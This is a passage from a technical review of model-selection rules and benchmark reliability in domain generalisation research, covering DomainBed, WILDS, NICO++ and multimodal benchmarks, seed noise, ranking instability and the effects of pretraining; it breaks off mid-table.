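Terra Incognita accounts for another fifth of the deficit, but the evidence there is weak. Most of the loss comes from a single camera location, where accuracy fell from 49.8 to 34.4 per cent, with standard errors of 4.4 and 5.6 points. Three of the other thirteen methods in DomainBed did better on Terra Incognita with leave-one-domain-out validation.

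Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran a larger search for ERM on PACS, with 100 settings instead of 20. Training-domain validation then reached 85.2 per cent, leave-one-domain-out validation 84.4 and the oracle 88.0. Leave-one-domain-out validation trailed training-domain validation by 0.8 points, down from 2.5, while the oracle led it by 2.8, up from 1.2. The oracle's lead should grow in a larger search, because each extra setting adds another model to compare on test-domain data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take this lead as a sign that better rules may be possible, and do not conclude that training-domain validation is the right one.

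### How the rule can select a model that has learned nothing

Coloured MNIST has two equally common labels, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The selected ERM model averages only 36.7 per cent. It scores 50.0 per cent on the +90% domain, 50.1 on +80% and 10.0 on −90%, with standard errors of at most 0.2 points. Seven of the other thirteen methods scored within half a point of 50, 50 and 10 on these domains.

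When +90% is the test domain, the training domains are +80% and −90%, and leave-one-domain-out validation trains on each in turn and measures accuracy on the other. In the +80% domain, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape (80 per cent against 75), so a network that trains well there learns to follow colour and gets 10 per cent right in the −90% domain. A network that trains well on −90% learns the opposite colour rule and gets 20 per cent right on +80%, which makes the average 15 per cent. Validation instead selects a network that gives every image the same label, because it gets 50 per cent right on both domains.

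The same arithmetic for all three test domains, assuming that a trained network relies entirely on colour, gives:

| Test domain | Validation score, network that learned colour | Validation score, network that learned nothing | ERM's actual test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | 15 | 50 | 50.0 |
| +80% | 10 | 50 | 50.1 |
| −90% | 85 | 50 | 10.0 |

The networks that learned nothing are probably very early checkpoints. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz exclude early checkpoints only from oracle selection, and the oracle result fits this explanation. An untrained network would score about 50 per cent on the −90% domain, but oracle selection, which was limited to fully trained networks, reached only 28.7 per cent.

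Training-domain validation avoids the problem on +90% and +80% because it trains on both remaining domains, where shape predicts the label better than colour does. The disagreement between those two domains is the only evidence that colour is unreliable, and it is missing when a network trains on just one of them. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports ERM scores of 72.2, 72.9 and 10.1 for this rule, almost the same as DomainBed's.

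### Training on one domain fewer

Coloured MNIST is an extreme case because removing one of its two training domains leaves only one. For PACS, the validation models train on two styles and the final model trains on three. Hyperparameters that suit two styles may not suit three, and the validation models also have less data. Training-domain validation avoids this mismatch because the model with the best validation score is the one that is tested.

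If the missing domain were the main problem, it should matter less in datasets with more domains, but the results for ERM fit this only partly. Leave-one-domain-out validation lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on DomainNet and Rotated MNIST, which have six domains each, and by 2.5 points on PACS, which has four. But it also lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on VLCS, which also has four. As Zaveri notes about similar experiments, holding out a training domain changes both the data used to train a model and the data used to test it, so the two effects can't be separated from these results.

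Liu and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when they used the rule only to choose checkpoints, with the hyperparameters fixed. ERM scored 65.8 per cent on Office-Home and 46.2 on Terra Incognita, and the two rules' scores differed by no more than 0.05 points. The leave-one-domain-out checkpoints were also better calibrated. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 11.7 to 9.3 points on Office-Home and from 32.3 to 28.6 on Terra Incognita.

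Another drawback of leave-one-domain-out validation is the computation it requires. *ADRMX* (2023) cites this as one reason to prefer training-domain validation. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports that most studies in that field also use training-domain validation.

### The case for leave-one-domain-out validation

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that DomainBed's result is misleading and that leave-one-domain-out validation is the better rule. Their argument starts from an error bound. Let $L(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ on a new domain and $\hat L(f)$ its average loss on $M$ training domains with $n$ examples each. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every model $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

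$$L(f)\le\hat L(f)+2\big[\mathcal R_{M}(\mathcal F)+\mathcal R_{Mn}(\mathcal F)\big]+3\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}}$$

Here $\mathcal R_k(\mathcal F)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the class can fit random noise on $k$ data points. The usual bound for a single distribution has one complexity term, based on all the examples. This bound adds a second, $\mathcal R_M(\mathcal F)$, based only on the number of domains. A flexible model can easily fit the peculiarities of three domains, however many images each contains. The best model for a new domain should therefore be simpler than the best model for new examples from the old domains, so it should need stronger *regularisation* (penalties or limits that keep a model simple).

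Researchers can estimate how much regularisation a new domain needs by holding out a whole training domain, but not by holding out images from the training domains. Holding out a domain works, at least on average, if the domains are random draws from one population. Li, Gouk and Hospedales therefore recommend regularised ERM, with the regularisation strength set by leave-one-domain-out validation.

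The bound is too loose to guarantee anything on these benchmarks. With three training domains and $\delta=0.05$, its last term alone is more than 2.35, although the loss can't exceed 1. The bound indicates which way to adjust the regularisation, but not by how much.

The experiments are more persuasive. Li, Gouk and Hospedales wanted to remove the randomness of neural network training, so they took fixed image features from a pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on top. It has a single hyperparameter, which controls how strongly the classifier is regularised, and they could search its whole range. With features from the larger of their two pretrained networks, the average accuracy on held-out domains was:

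| Dataset | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Office-Home | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 97.2 | 95.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 |

They also tried a smaller network, and raw pixels for Rotated MNIST, making eleven comparisons in all. Leave-one-domain-out validation did better in eight and was worse by 0.2 points or less in the other three. It selected stronger regularisation in all eleven, as the theory predicts.

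Li, Gouk and Hospedales call this result decisive, and attribute DomainBed's opposite finding to a search that was too sparse and noisy for deep networks. Most of the deficit disappeared in the larger PACS search, which gives their explanation some support. But they did not test Coloured MNIST, which caused most of the deficit in DomainBed, and a linear classifier with one hyperparameter is much easier to tune than a ResNet-50. Their results show that the rule can choose one regularisation setting well, but do not establish that it is the better rule for deep networks.

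### Validation on other domains in WILDS

WILDS provides separate validation domains, such as the 32 validation cameras in iWildCam. Choosing a model on these domains resembles a single round of leave-one-domain-out validation, without the retraining. It works only if models that do well on the validation domains also do well on the test domains.

In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found that the link between validation and test performance could be weak. They reran the ERM baseline for iWildCam and picked two checkpoints from each run, one with the best validation accuracy and one with the best validation macro F1. The checkpoints picked for accuracy scored 66.6 per cent on the validation cameras and 68.6 on the test cameras, while those picked for macro F1 scored 64.1 and 69.0. Those picked for accuracy were therefore 2.5 points ahead in validation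 but 0.4 behind in the test. These are averages over only three runs, and Irie and colleagues did not calculate a correlation over a large set of models, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

There are good reasons to expect the link to be weak on iWildCam, though. Half the cameras recorded fewer than five of the 182 classes, according to Irie and colleagues, so two groups of cameras can record quite different animals. Koh and colleagues note that the validation cameras also have a smaller share of empty frames, and that macro F1 averages over only the species present. Many species have ten or fewer test photos (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021), so their F1 scores are very noisy.

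Irie and colleagues also evaluated checkpoints every 1,000 training steps instead of once per epoch. On iWildCam this raised validation accuracy from 64.7 to 66.6 per cent and macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3. Some rise was likely anyway, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of a few.

Their results on FMoW, the satellite image dataset, are harder to dismiss because the test score improved too. Reducing the batch size (the number of images the network processes before each update) from 64 to 20 raised worst-region test accuracy from 31.4 to 34.4 per cent. A higher learning rate and more frequent checkpoints brought it to 34.8. Fish, a method designed for domain shift, had reached 34.6. Validation accuracy also rose, so a researcher could have found the better batch size without looking at the test set.

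### Leakage through the search range

A researcher can follow DomainBed's procedure exactly and still use the test domain. Suppose early experiments on PACS show that high learning rates do badly on sketches, the test domain. The researcher narrows the range of learning rates, draws 20 settings from the new range, and selects among them by training-domain validation. The final search doesn't use the sketches, but their labels have already helped to rule out the worst settings.

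Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, raise this problem and propose testing each trained model on several unseen domains, so that no one can tune it to a single domain. To see whether this would help, they measured how much oracle selection gained over ordinary selection when one choice had to serve one, two or three test domains. They used two groups of three test domains from DomainNet and two from NICO++, where the domains are settings such as grass and water:

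| Test domains | Gain with one | Gain with two | Gain with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The gain is smaller in every group but does not disappear. These figures are for models chosen openly using test labels. Narrowing the search range in advance probably leaks less test information, but how much is unknown because papers rarely describe the experiments that preceded the final search.

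Mixing selection rules also makes results harder to compare. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses oracle selection for Coloured MNIST and training-domain validation for Office-Home. The paper states this, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend, but a reader who compares only the scores could miss it. The choice of selection rule can matter more than the choice of method. IRM, which Coloured MNIST was built to test, scores 52.0 per cent on it with training-domain validation and 67.7 per cent with oracle selection.

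### A rule fixed before the test

The design of a selection rule can leak in the same way as a search range. If researchers try ten rules on PACS and publish the one with the best test accuracy, they have used the test labels to choose the rule, even if the rule itself uses only training domains. Zaveri tried to avoid this by developing a rule on VLCS and Office-Home, with their test results in view, and then fixing it before running anything on Terra Incognita and SVIRO. The rule combines two kinds of validation:

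1. Score 64 hyperparameter settings by training-domain validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, leave out each training domain in turn and measure accuracy on it.
3. Select the setting with the highest mean accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains.

The standard deviation penalises settings that work well on some domains and badly on others. Over the 14 test domains of the two new datasets, with each dataset given equal weight, the rule beat plain training-domain validation by 0.097 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine. Results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car model. In all 14 cases, the selected setting had a better leave-one-domain-out score than the one it replaced, as Zaveri had intended, but this did not consistently improve test accuracy.

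The VLCS and Office-Home results suggest why. Across all 64 settings on Office-Home, the plain leave-one-domain-out average had a rank correlation of 0.98 with test accuracy, compared with 0.94 for training-domain validation. On VLCS, training-domain validation had the higher correlation, at 0.81 compared with 0.67. A high correlation may come mostly from ranking bad settings low, but selection depends on the order of the few best. Over the eight test domains of these two datasets, the setting picked by training-domain validation fell 0.9 points short of the best available, compared with 2.1 points for the leave-one-domain-out average.

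Zaveri later compared ten rules on all four datasets, each time choosing the best rule on three and applying it to the fourth. Models selected this way scored an average of 0.4 points lower than those selected by training-domain validation. All these experiments used a partly frozen ResNet-18 and only 200 training updates, so longer training might change the result.

### Choosing checkpoints by the quality of their probabilities

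Training runs often contain good checkpoints that are missed when checkpoints are selected by validation. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), one network scored 1.03 points below ERM with checkpoints selected by validation on the training domains, and 2.80 points above it with oracle selection from the same runs. Part of that difference must be luck, because oracle selection takes the highest of many noisy test scores, but a better selection rule might recover the rest.

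Liu and colleagues look for additional information in the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. Two checkpoints can be equally accurate on the training domains while one of them is far more confident in its mistakes. Their rule, *accuracy-constrained reliability selection*, works within a single training run:

1. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on unseen images from the training domains, and keep those within 0.5 points of the best.
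2. For each remaining checkpoint, compute two errors on the same images: the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability, and a calibration error averaged over classes.
3. Rescale each error so that it runs from 0 to 1 among the remaining checkpoints.
4. Select the checkpoint whose larger error is smallest.

The accuracy limit in step 1 is essential. When Liu and colleagues chose models by calibration error alone on Office-Home, they selected the untrained network in about 95 per cent of runs, and test accuracy was around 2 per cent. An untrained network is well calibrated because its predictions all have low confidence and are usually wrong.

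The full rule was tested on 540 training runs, covering five training methods on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, with 51 checkpoints per run. The two errors and the 0.5-point limit were chosen using PACS. On the 360 runs from the other two datasets, accuracy on the held-out domain was 0.21 points higher than when choosing by validation accuracy alone (95 per cent interval −0.06 to +0.50). Negative log-likelihood fell by 0.030 (interval 0.012 to 0.048), and calibration also improved. The rule therefore improved the predicted probabilities but did not clearly change accuracy. In 76 of the 540 runs, the checkpoint it chose was at least one point less accurate on the test domain than the one chosen by validation accuracy.

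Simpler techniques work as well as Liu and colleagues' selection rule, or better. Temperature scaling divides a trained model's raw outputs by a single number, which adjusts its confidence without changing its answers. When Liu and colleagues fitted that number on the training domains, the two selection rules had almost the same calibration error. On Office-Home, they also averaged the weights of many checkpoints instead of choosing one. The averaged network reached 62.6 per cent accuracy, against 61.0 for their rule, and also gave better probabilities.

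## How reliable the rankings of methods are

DomainBed and WILDS let researchers compare training methods under equal conditions. On both benchmarks, methods designed to generalise to new domains did little or no better than ERM on average. But rankings can change with the random seed, the choice of domains or the dataset, so the order of methods is much less certain than a leaderboard makes it look.

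### Fourteen methods in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with thirteen other methods on all seven datasets. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 66.6 per cent accuracy and four methods did better, led by CORAL at 67.5. CORAL penalises differences between training domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. IRM, which tries to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain, averaged 65.4.

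| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet (discourages reliance on image style) | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup (trains on blends of images from different domains) | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG (simulates domain shift during training) | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
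| MMD (aligns features, like CORAL) | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, CORAL's average was 1.8 points above ERM's with leave-one-domain-out validation. This contradicts their statement that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. The lead is still weak evidence that CORAL is better than ERM, because nearly two thirds of it came from Terra Incognita and Coloured MNIST, where scores under this rule were noisy.

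They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but this does not show that the methods are equally good. Treating the published standard errors for the seven datasets as independent gives CORAL's 0.9-point lead with training-domain validation a standard error of about 0.3. The lead is therefore close to the significance threshold for a single planned comparison with three repetitions, though the test should be stricter for the best of thirteen methods.

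The scores are so close partly because most of the methods can turn into ERM. Many add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, and they are the same as ERM when the penalty's weight is zero. A hyperparameter search will choose a small weight if the penalty doesn't improve the validation score.

The bottom of the ranking depends heavily on DomainNet. MMD scored 23.4 per cent there with a standard error of 9.5, which suggests that at least one of the three repetitions largely failed to train. Without DomainNet, MMD trails ERM by less than one point instead of 3.3, and IRM trails it by about a quarter of a point instead of 1.2. Yu and colleagues later found that MMD's training loss did not fall with DomainBed's range of penalty strengths, so they lowered the range. MMD then equalled ERM on DomainNet at 39.3 per cent, although they had also changed the pretraining. MMD may therefore have come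 last in DomainBed mostly because the search range was badly chosen.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can prove in general that a method does not beat ERM, because the proof would have to cover every possible setting. Their negative result holds for their datasets, networks and searches, and a better implementation of a method might still beat ERM. RSC, which during training hides the features that most influence a network's predictions, had a published score of 87.8 per cent on PACS. It reached only 85.2 per cent in DomainBed, just below ERM's 85.5.

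"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", the paper that introduced DomainBed, also questions whether some of the datasets leave any room for improvement. A network trained on realistic pictures may be unable to recognise cartoons, and nobody knows the highest achievable score. If ERM already scores close to that maximum, the benchmark can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### WILDS and a multimodal benchmark

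Koh and colleagues tested existing methods for distribution shift, including CORAL and IRM, on WILDS. The gap between ID and OOD performance remained, and no method consistently beat ERM. The comparison somewhat favours ERM because most hyperparameters had been tuned for it.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, asked the same question about models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on three tasks: recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging sentiment. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains. These are some of their average accuracies on held-out domains, for ERM and two of the specialised methods:

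| Dataset | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (actions in three kitchens), video and sound | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| HAC (actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures), video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| HUST motor (faults under four operating conditions), vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 |

"Marginal" seems too harsh a word for MOOSA's gains over ERM. MOOSA, which gives the network extra puzzles to solve across different types of input, beat ERM by 1.0 to 8.3 points in all ten comparisons that trained on several domains. Eight of the ten use the same two datasets with different combinations of inputs, so they are not independent, but an 8-point gain on motor faults is large.

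The evidence better supports another of their conclusions, that no method is best everywhere. MBCD scored highest on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound, but lowest of all nine methods on motor faults.

Methods also have plenty of room to improve on these datasets. Networks trained on the test domain reached 92.8 per cent on HAC with video and sound, almost 22 points above the best method trained without that domain, and 99.9 per cent on motor faults.

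### Random seeds

On Camelyon17, changing only the random seed gave ERM's test accuracy a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If two equally good methods both vary this much and researchers run each ten times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be luck. With three runs each, the standard error is 5.2 points, and even a 10-point gap would be unconvincing.

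Three repetitions are also too few to estimate reliably how much scores vary between repetitions. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. So a small error bar in DomainBed may mean that a method is stable, or that the three repetitions happened to agree.

The choice of seed also affects results on PACS, more for some methods than others. In the NICO++ paper, Zhang and colleagues trained each method with three seeds, and the standard deviation was 0.8 points for ERM, 1.0 for CORAL and 3.0 for IRM. All three are larger than CORAL's lead over ERM on PACS in DomainBed, which was 0.7 points.

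### One domain can decide the winner

More repetitions would reduce this noise, but they would not add any domains. On HUST motor, where the four domains are operating conditions, a single condition puts ERM ahead of MBCD:

| Held-out condition | ERM | MBCD | ERM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.25 | 42.89 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 83.92 | 83.72 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 76.25 | 79.31 | −3.06 |
| 4 | 77.17 | 70.64 | +6.53 |
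| Average of all four | 69.90 | 69.14 | +0.76 |
| Average without condition 4 | 67.47 | 68.64 | −1.17 |

In general, let $d_k$ be one method's lead on domain $k$ and $\bar d$ its average lead over $K$ domains. Without domain $j$, the average lead is

$$\frac{K\bar d-d_j}{K-1}$$

Dropping domain $j$ turns a positive average lead negative if the lead on that domain, $d_j$, is greater than $K\bar d$. With four domains, an average lead of 0.9 points turns negative if the method leads by more than 3.6 points on the dropped domain. In the HUST motor ranking, first-placed MOOSA beats second-placed GMP by 0.8 points on average, but without condition 1 GMP is ahead by 0.2.

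Leaving one domain's score out of the average only partly tests how much the ranking depends on that domain, because the other three networks were still trained on it. Removing the domain from the dataset would also change their training data, and could alter the ranking further.

ERM's 0.76-point lead has a standard error of about 2 points if the four conditions are treated as a random sample of all operating conditions. They were not randomly sampled, and the four tests are not independent because their training sets overlap. A method that happens to learn well from one condition can score higher on all three of the others.

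### Spread across seeds and across test domains

Most papers report the spread of a score across repeated runs. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, also report the spread across test domains. DGSAM is a training method that looks for network weights where small changes do not raise the loss much in any of the training domains. The figures for ERM show how different the two spreads are:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs | Standard deviation across test domains |
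|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| Office-Home | 67.0 | 0.4 | 10.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.0 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| DomainNet | 42.3 | 0.4 | 19.1 |

Song and colleagues argue that a high average can be misleading, because a method may do very well on test domains that resemble the training domains and badly on the rest. They therefore treat a small spread in accuracy across test domains as a sign of robustness. On PACS, DGSAM raised the average to 88.5 per cent and lowered the spread to 5.2 points. It did slightly worse than ERM on photos, the easiest domain, and better on the other three.

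A method can reduce its spread by doing worse on easy domains, so a low spread is not always good. A method that got 20 per cent right on every domain would have no spread. On DomainNet, IRM had a spread of 15.2 points compared with ERM's 19.1, but its average was 8.4 points lower. Zhang and colleagues, in the NICO++ paper, also object that the spread means little in leave-one-domain-out evaluation, because each score comes from a network trained on different data. They would calculate it only for a single network tested on several domains.

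To compare two methods, researchers need to know how much the difference between their scores varies across domains. Both methods may find sketches hard and photos easy, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. On HUST motor, for instance, ERM's scores varied by more than 40 points across domains, but its lead over MBCD varied by less than 10.

Recent papers make paired comparisons, but often only across seeds. *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) tests an addition to four existing training objectives, with three seeds each. This gives 12 matched pairs per dataset, and on PACS the improvement is statistically significant. That is good evidence that the improvement is not due to a lucky seed. But the difference in each pair is averaged over the same four held-out styles, so the test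 provides no evidence that the improvement would carry over to a fifth style.

### Changing the training domains

A ranking can also change when the training domains change but the test domain stays the same. Zhang and colleagues showed this with Chinese characters in *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*. They divided 280 printed fonts into three domains (standard, distorted and handwriting-style), trained on two at a time, and tested on real handwriting. Methods that did better than others with one pair often did worse with another. CORAL was one of two methods that kept their advantage with every pair. The same experiment on DomainNet, with sketches as the test domain, gave a mostly stable ranking.

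When trained on all three groups of fonts, several methods easily beat ERM, unlike in DomainBed. With 100 different characters, ERM scored 60.6 per cent, CORAL 71.6 and IB-ERM, the best method, 77.3. IB-ERM adds a limit on how much information the network's features can carry. The experiment used DomainBed's software and its search over 20 settings with three repetitions, so a more lenient protocol does not explain the gains. However, the result rests on a single test domain.

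CORAL also lost its lead over ERM when the task grew to 1,000 characters, scoring 59.7 per cent against ERM's 63.7, while IB-ERM stayed ahead at 71.7. Preparing the images differently made more difference than any of these methods. In the 100-character version, converting the greyscale images to pure black and white raised ERM's accuracy from 16.4 to 60.6 per cent.

### Testing each network on several unseen domains

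Yu and colleagues proposed testing each network on several domains. To do this, they divided the six domains of DomainNet into three pairs, and did the same for NICO++. They trained each network on two pairs and tested it on the third. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have too few domains for this, so on those datasets they still held out one domain at a time.

Yu and colleagues' new leaderboards rank ten methods quite differently from the old one. RSC rose from seventh to second, while SagNet dropped from fourth to ninth. But they also replaced the pretrained weights, so the effect of testing on several domains can't be isolated. Some of the changes in rank reflect tiny differences in accuracy. On the leaderboard for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the methods ranked second to seventh scored between 71.6 and 72.0 per cent.

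SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in a training run, was the exception and came first on every leaderboard. It beat ERM by 3.3 points with a ResNet-50 and by 2.0 with the vision transformer. A lead of that size across several networks and datasets is much better evidence than a half-point lead on one average.

The proposal has drawbacks. Holding out two of six domains leaves four for training instead of five. Yu and colleagues also reduced the number of training runs for each method and test set from 60 to 12, by trying 10 settings once and then retraining the best one with two more seeds. This saves a lot of computation, but their error bars no longer include the variation between searches. They also dropped Terra Incognita because its results fluctuated so much. This makes the leaderboard more stable but removes the only DomainBed dataset whose domains are physical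 sites.

### More domains and measured shift in NICO++

NICO++, a dataset that allows testing on several domains, contains about 232,000 photos of 80 kinds of object. Each kind appears in ten domains shared by all kinds, such as grass, water and dim light, and in ten others specific to that kind. To build it, Zhang and colleagues searched the web with more than 32,000 combinations of terms, downloaded over a million images and had two people check each one. Only six of the shared domains were public when they published their results.

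They also tried to measure how the domains differ. *Covariate shift* is a change in the images themselves, and *concept shift* is a change in which label an image should have. Let $f_{\text{tr}}$ and $f_{\text{te}}$ be the correct labelling rules in the training and test domains. If every mistake counts equally, their main measure of concept shift is

$$M_{\text{cpt}}=\max\big\{P_{\text{tr}}(f_{\text{tr}}\neq f_{\text{te}}),\;P_{\text{te}}(f_{\text{tr}}\neq f_{\text{te}})\big\}$$

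This is how often the two rules disagree, in whichever domain they disagree more. The measure of covariate shift, $M_{\text{cov}}$, is the largest amount by which the rate of disagreement between any two classifiers can change from one domain to the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any classifier $h$,

$$\text{test error}(h)\;\ge\;M_{\text{cpt}}-M_{\text{cov}}-\text{training error}(h)$$

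They conclude that a good benchmark should have a large covariate shift, to make the task hard, and a small concept shift, to keep it solvable. Their estimates favour NICO++:

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.537 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.505 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.612 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.192 |

These numbers should not be taken literally. According to the estimates for PACS, a network that fits its training data almost perfectly must misclassify about 21 per cent of the test images, but ERM misclassified only 14.5 per cent in DomainBed. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that Zhang and colleagues had to use trained networks in place of the correct labelling rules. A network's failure to recognise sketches then counts as evidence of concept shift, even though the correct label for a sketch of a horse is still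 "horse".

The evidence on seed noise is more convincing. For ERM, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.57 to 0.82 points on the other four datasets. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because DomainNet has far more images than NICO++. With two NICO++ domains held out at a time, ERM and IRM both averaged 77.4 per cent and CORAL averaged 78.6. CORAL's lead of 1.2 points is much larger than the seed noise, which was not true on PACS. But the six public NICO++ domains are all types of web photo, so the small error bar does not show that the lead would hold in a hospital.

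### Different benchmarks, different winners

CORAL has been in enough of these comparisons to show how far a ranking carries over:

| Comparison | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, seven datasets, training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 65.4 |
| NICO++, two domains held out at a time | 77.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| New leaderboard, ResNet-50 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| New leaderboard, vision transformer | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 |
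| Printed to handwritten characters, 100 characters | 60.6 | 71.6 | 48.1 |
| Printed to handwritten characters, 1,000 characters | 63.7 | 59.7 | not tested |

CORAL beats ERM in five of the six rows, but the first four rows share several datasets, so they are not independent evidence. CORAL's lead ranges from almost nothing to 11 points, and a user with a new task could not predict its size from any one of these results.

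Rankings can differ even more between benchmarks built to test shortcuts. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for identifying the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Scores varied by similar amounts on both, so the rankings did not disagree because one benchmark had become too easy to separate the methods.

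Each score is a method's lowest accuracy on any group of examples, such as land birds in front of water, rather than its average over held-out domains. The scores therefore do not directly show that leave-one-domain-out rankings disagree in the same way. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement between datasets in WILDS, but Koh and colleagues had compared only a handful of methods, too few for reliable correlations.

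Bell and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks measure different things. To check, they train one network with ERM and another that gives small groups more weight, which makes shortcuts less useful. They then compare how well the two predict the labels $Y$ of the worst-performing group from its inputs $X$:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\text{reweighted network})}{P(Y\mid X,\text{ERM network})}$$

A high $K$ means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so a method that removes shortcuts could do well on Waterbirds but help little on NICO++.

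They recommend that users calculate $K$ for their own data and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. On six of eight test datasets, the method chosen this way had higher worst-group accuracy than the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The mean gain was only about 0.3 points, and on one dataset the chosen method was 3.6 points worse.

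## Pretraining can make the held-out domain familiar

Leave-one-domain-out evaluation keeps the test domain out of fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained network trains on the benchmark, but not out of pretraining. When PACS sketches are held out, the network does not train on those particular sketches, but it may start from weights learned on millions of other drawings. Yu and colleagues point out that the formal definition of domain generalisation does not mention pretrained weights, so this breaks no rule.

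### A larger network gains more than a better method

The pretrained network that a method starts from is called its *backbone*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 on other datasets besides PACS, and report that the larger network raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points. Their averages include Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST, for which the network did not change. On the other five datasets the gain is 5.3 points:

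| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | Gain from the larger network | CORAL's gain over ERM, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.8 | 77.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| PACS | 79.1 | 85.5 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Office-Home | 60.0 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 40.0 | 46.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| DomainNet | 35.3 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 58.0 | 63.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

Of the thirteen specialised methods, CORAL had the largest gain on these datasets, about a quarter of the gain from the larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on new domains depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy.

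A method can also beat ERM when the backbone is frozen, with its weights fixed during training, but not when it is fine-tuned. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method that had the highest accuracy on every held-out domain of PACS, VLCS and Office-Home with a frozen backbone. With a fully fine-tuned ResNet-18, it scored 95.0 per cent on PACS when photos were held out, and ERM scored 95.1. Photos are the easiest PACS domain, so the method might still help on the other three.

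Both of DomainBed's networks learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so the ablation can't show how much the content of the pretraining data matters.

### ImageNet weights favour photographs

Yu and colleagues looked for the influence of ImageNet by training ERM in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates the whole network. *Linear probing* freezes the network and trains only the last layer, so it relies much more on what the network learned in pretraining. With enough training data, fine-tuning should normally win. They also measured how far each test domain is from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that a trained network extracts from them. These are their results for a ResNet-50, ordered by distance:

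| Held-out domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photos | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
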